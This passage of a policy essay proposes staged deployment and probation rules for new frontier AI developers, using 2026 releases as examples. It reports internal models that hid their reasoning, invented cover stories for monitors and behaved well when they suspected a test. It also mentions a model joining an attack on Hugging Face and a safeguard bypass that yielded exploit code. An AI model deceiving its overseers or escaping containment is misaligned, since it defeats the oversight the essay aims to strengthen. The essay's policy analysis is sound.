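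Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that older and weaker models could do the same, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

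Anthropic adds that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Outsiders can't easily check this. Officials had reportedly told CAISI that month to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after two White House offices asked it to. About 20 partners got access, and OpenAI's chief executive told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. A White House official denied that the government had approved the launch, saying that companies need no such permission (Axios'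 *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to a small group of cyber defenders on 28 October. It reported that no attack succeeded against the model in Gray Swan's test of hidden malicious instructions, and that alerts for serious misbehaviour in its own coding environments had fallen by almost 80% (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Google also took part in the government's voluntary testing (TrustList, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). General access began on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

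| Model | Who limited access | Who could use it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Nearly 50 partners, then about 150 more | From April, with no general release |
| Claude Fable 5 | The US government, by order | Nobody, after three days of general access | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | About 20 partners | 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Selected cyber defenders | 13 days |

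A 13-day trial with a few partners can reveal common faults but not rare ones. Suppose 20 partners each give a model 1,000 tasks a day for 13 days and see no serious failures. The 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failures is then about 1 in 87,000. If the public then gives the model 10 million tasks a day, it could still fail seriously about 115 times a day.

Trusted partners also don't try to misuse a model, but they can tell the developer whether its safeguards get in the way of legitimate work. Learning this was one of OpenAI's aims in the preview. To look for ways the model could be misused, OpenAI relied on expert attackers and more than 700,000 GPU-hours of computing, according to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*.

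### Finding partners and evaluators

Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years before the Fable 5 dispute, but a start-up may not know which officials to contact.

In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up the voluntary testing process. The government may have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The law firm Lathrop GPM explains that the National Security Agency uses a classified set of tests to decide which models the process covers. A start-up can't run classified tests, so it has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

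The White House finished the detailed framework on 1 August but showed it only to selected companies. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), smaller and open-source developers were generally left out. More than 25 organizations asked for the framework to be published, and the administration later refused to hand over key documents (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The government has good reason to keep test questions secret, since developers could train their models on the answers, but this doesn't justify hiding the procedure from the companies that have to follow it.

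A voluntary process can also miss a newcomer. OpenAI had shown officials its plans for GPT-5.6 before they asked it to limit the release. An unknown company could launch an equally strong model before officials had heard of it, unless the law required notice before training.

Finding trusted partners would also be hard. A hospital or bank has little reason to give an unfamiliar company's model access to its systems. The easiest partners to recruit might be other companies that share the start-up's investors, but those companies would have an interest in a good result. A regulator could instead keep a list of organizations willing to try new models, pay them for their time and assign several to each entrant. These organizations would need the skill to notice faults and the freedom to report them directly to the regulator. A financial stake does not always stop a company from documenting faults.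 Amazon's researchers documented the hole in Fable 5's safeguards even though Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

The regulator should assign the evaluators, because a developer that picks its own may choose a lenient one. It should also fund them. Anthropic has promised to provide the government with staff and a large amount of computing for tests. This helps, but a small company can't match it, and evaluators who depend on a company's help may find it awkward to criticize it. With its own budget, the regulator could reserve testing time for newcomers so that they don't wait behind every new release from OpenAI or Google.

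### A ladder for a first model

The table shows how a newcomer might release its first frontier model while keeping the weights private. All numbers are illustrative. A "universal bypass" is a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards for a whole class of harmful tasks.

| Stage | Cap on exposure | Evidence needed to advance | What sends the developer back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use, at least 2 weeks | 50 named employees; the model has no internet access and can't change the company's training code or security | Hired attackers fail to steal a dummy file; staff shut the model down within 15 minutes in a drill; inspectors can read all the test logs | The model escapes its test environment or logs are missing: all use stops |
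| Outside testers, at least 4 weeks | 100 testers assigned by the regulator, working on the developer's servers | No universal bypass in 2,000 hours of attempts; a fix for every serious finding within 7 days | A universal bypass or a concealed finding: back to internal use |
| Limited customers, at least 12 weeks | 1,000 verified users, then 10,000 after 4 weeks and 100,000 after 8; no control of critical infrastructure | At most 3 serious failures in 30,000 randomly chosen conversations; a report on every serious incident within 72 hours | A death or serious injury linked to the model, or a concealed incident: back to outside testers |
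| General access | The number of users may at most double each month for the first 6 months | The conditions for ending probation | A universal bypass: back to limited customers within 24 hours |

Suppose a start-up begins internal use on 1 March and admits the outside testers on 15 March. On 4 April, one of them finds a universal bypass of the safeguards against cyberattacks. The company closes outside access, trains a better filter and readmits the testers on 25 April for another four weeks. It admits its first customers on 23 May and opens general access on 15 August, nearly six weeks later than if nothing had gone wrong.

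The regulator would learn a lot about the company from those six weeks. If testers send every serious finding to both the regulator and the company, the regulator can see whether the company reports it promptly and accurately. A start-up that reports a bypass and bears the cost of the delay has shown some of the candour and restraint that a new company otherwise can't demonstrate. The regulator should therefore penalise concealment far more heavily than an honest setback, for example by sending the company back to the start.

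The size of each step matters too. If n uses pass without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A further m uses could then bring up to

3m/n

failures on average. After a clean stage, a tenfold increase in use could thus produce as many as 30. A regulator might accept this for faults that the company can repair, such as a deleted file with a backup, but not for fatal ones.

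Deciding what counts as a serious bypass is harder than the table suggests. Anthropic and its partners are drafting a scale based on how much a bypass adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low because every model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, but Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion. The Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic thought Mythos 5 too dangerous for the public, so Fable 5 could be a national security risk if its safeguards were easy to bypass. A regulator could use such a scale, but someone other than the developer should score the bypasses.

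The developer must also be able to move back a stage. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, so an order that covered some users shut out all of them. Before general access, a newcomer should show that it can restrict one group of users, or one ability, without turning off the whole service.

The ladder takes 18 weeks, compared with the 13 days that OpenAI and Google took. Google launched Carbon two weeks after its previous model, so a newcomer's product could be out of date by the time everyone can buy it. However, the newcomer could start selling in the seventh week, and outside testers could start with a half-trained version. If evaluators agree that a model is clearly weaker than those already on sale, the regulator could shorten the stages.

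### Harms that a cap on users won't prevent

A cap on users gives less protection against a single attacker than it seems to. If one person in a million wanted to build a biological weapon and customers were a random sample of the public, 10,000 users would include such a person about 1% of the time. But the real chance would be higher because attackers would look for a way in, perhaps by stealing a customer's password.

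The regulator must therefore also limit what the model will do, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Some abilities may never be suitable for general access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that a later version, Mythos 5.1, also went only to a small set of vetted organizations.

Because a developer can't recall published weights, publication should be a separate step after general access. Before that step, evaluators would have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and test the model without them. A company like Arcee would therefore have to run its model as a paid service for several months before publishing the weights. The delay would hurt a business built on open weights, but it may be the only chance to find a serious problem while the company can still fix it. Weights stolen at any stage can't be recalled either, so the developer's protection against theft should be tested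 first.

Internal use may be the most dangerous stage, because the model is new, its safeguards are unfinished, and staff may want it to write code on the company's own computers. An unreleased OpenAI model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and Mills reports that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have found their most advanced models difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", though some people at the companies have suggested keeping the strongest models for internal use only.

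The cap on the first stage therefore has to cover what the model can access, since one employee could give it control of thousands of machines. Inspections also have to continue for as long as the model is in use. Otherwise a company like Safe Superintelligence could stay in the first stage for years, using increasingly strong models without asking to advance.

Models that recognize tests are harder to deal with. Mills's sources described internal models that hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Such a model could pass the first two stages by behaving well whenever it suspected a test. The limited-customer stage helps because evaluators can compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real work. If it cheats in 1 of 1,000 test tasks but in 20 of 1,000 similar tasks for customers, evaluators should distrust its other test results. If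 the two rates match, the model may still be waiting for an opportunity that small customers don't offer, such as control of a power station. The regulator would need to restrict the model's access to such systems even if it passed every stage perfectly.

### When should probation end?

A new developer is still on probation after it reaches general access. During this period, the regulator visits more often and limits the company's growth. The regulator also needs a rule for when to end these measures.

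Elapsed time is easy to measure, and waiting gives slow problems a chance to appear. But a company can let time pass while hardly anyone uses its model, and new banks failed most often after their first few years. Regulators should therefore treat elapsed time only as a minimum requirement, counted from when the model becomes generally available.

The number of releases is easier to manipulate, because a company can split one upgrade into five. A second major model is still worth waiting for, because it shows whether the company repeats its checks once it has customers and revenue to lose, and perhaps after some of the original safety staff have left.

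Volume of use gives good evidence about a model's common faults. But if regulators made it the main test for lifting restrictions, they would lift them first for the fastest-growing companies, and rapid growth was a warning sign at ValuJet and at many failed banks. A start-up could also give its model away to reach the required volume sooner.

How the company handles trouble should count most, because it tests what the other measures leave out. A regulator can't wait for a disaster, and a careful company may never have one, but every developer operating at high volume will have smaller failures. The regulator can measure how many of these the company notices. Suppose independent reviewers find 40 serious faults in a random sample of conversations. A company that had already recorded 36 of them has effective monitoring, while one that had recorded 10 is missing three-quarters of its problems.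 An inspector would worry more about a company that had reported no faults after millions of conversations than about one that had reported dozens, because the first is probably failing to notice them.

Monitoring shows whether a company notices problems, but not whether it will accept losing money to fix them. To judge that, the regulator needs at least one case in which the company withdrew a feature, delayed a launch or returned to an earlier deployment stage. If no real case arises, a surprise drill that interrupts a paid service for an hour can substitute, but it provides weaker evidence.

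A reasonable rule might require two years of general access, two major models, a detection rate of at least 80% and one costly decision in favour of safety. These numbers are also illustrative. Regulators should remove the extra supervision gradually, lifting the limit on growth first and ending the additional inspections a year or two later. They should restore some of it if the number of users jumps suddenly or the people who run the safety team leave.

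### The company's record and the model's record

A company's record of good conduct should carry over to its next model. If it reported incidents honestly, protected its weights and moved back a stage when it had to, it should have to prove this again only if the people or procedures change.

A new model has no track record of its own, just as a redesigned rocket loses much of the credit for earlier flights. Each major model should therefore start at the first stage of deployment, whoever built it. A company that has finished probation could move through the stages faster and begin with higher caps on customer numbers. It might spend two weeks with outside testers instead of four, and start with 100,000 customers instead of 1,000 because it has already shown that it can monitor that many.

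Established developers should go through the same stages. Their models are usually the most capable and reach the most people, so an unnoticed fault can do more harm. The internal stage matters even more for them because they have the strongest unreleased models. They also still need outside checks despite their records, as Amazon's discovery about Fable 5 showed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also argues for verifiable evidence over "institutional faith".

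However, OpenAI's objection to the GPT-5.6 preview is serious. It said that government-controlled access shouldn't become the default because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computers against attack. Requiring staged deployment for every minor update would make this much worse. The regulator could require a developer to go through every stage only when it trains a new model from scratch, when tests show a large gain in a dangerous ability, or when the model gets new powers over other computers. For a small update, the developer would only need to repeat the relevant tests.

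OpenAI also wants a repeatable process, and Anthropic wants laws that apply equally to all frontier developers. Newcomers would gain most from both, because a start-up with 40 employees needs release terms it can look up, while OpenAI could send experts to Washington to negotiate its own.
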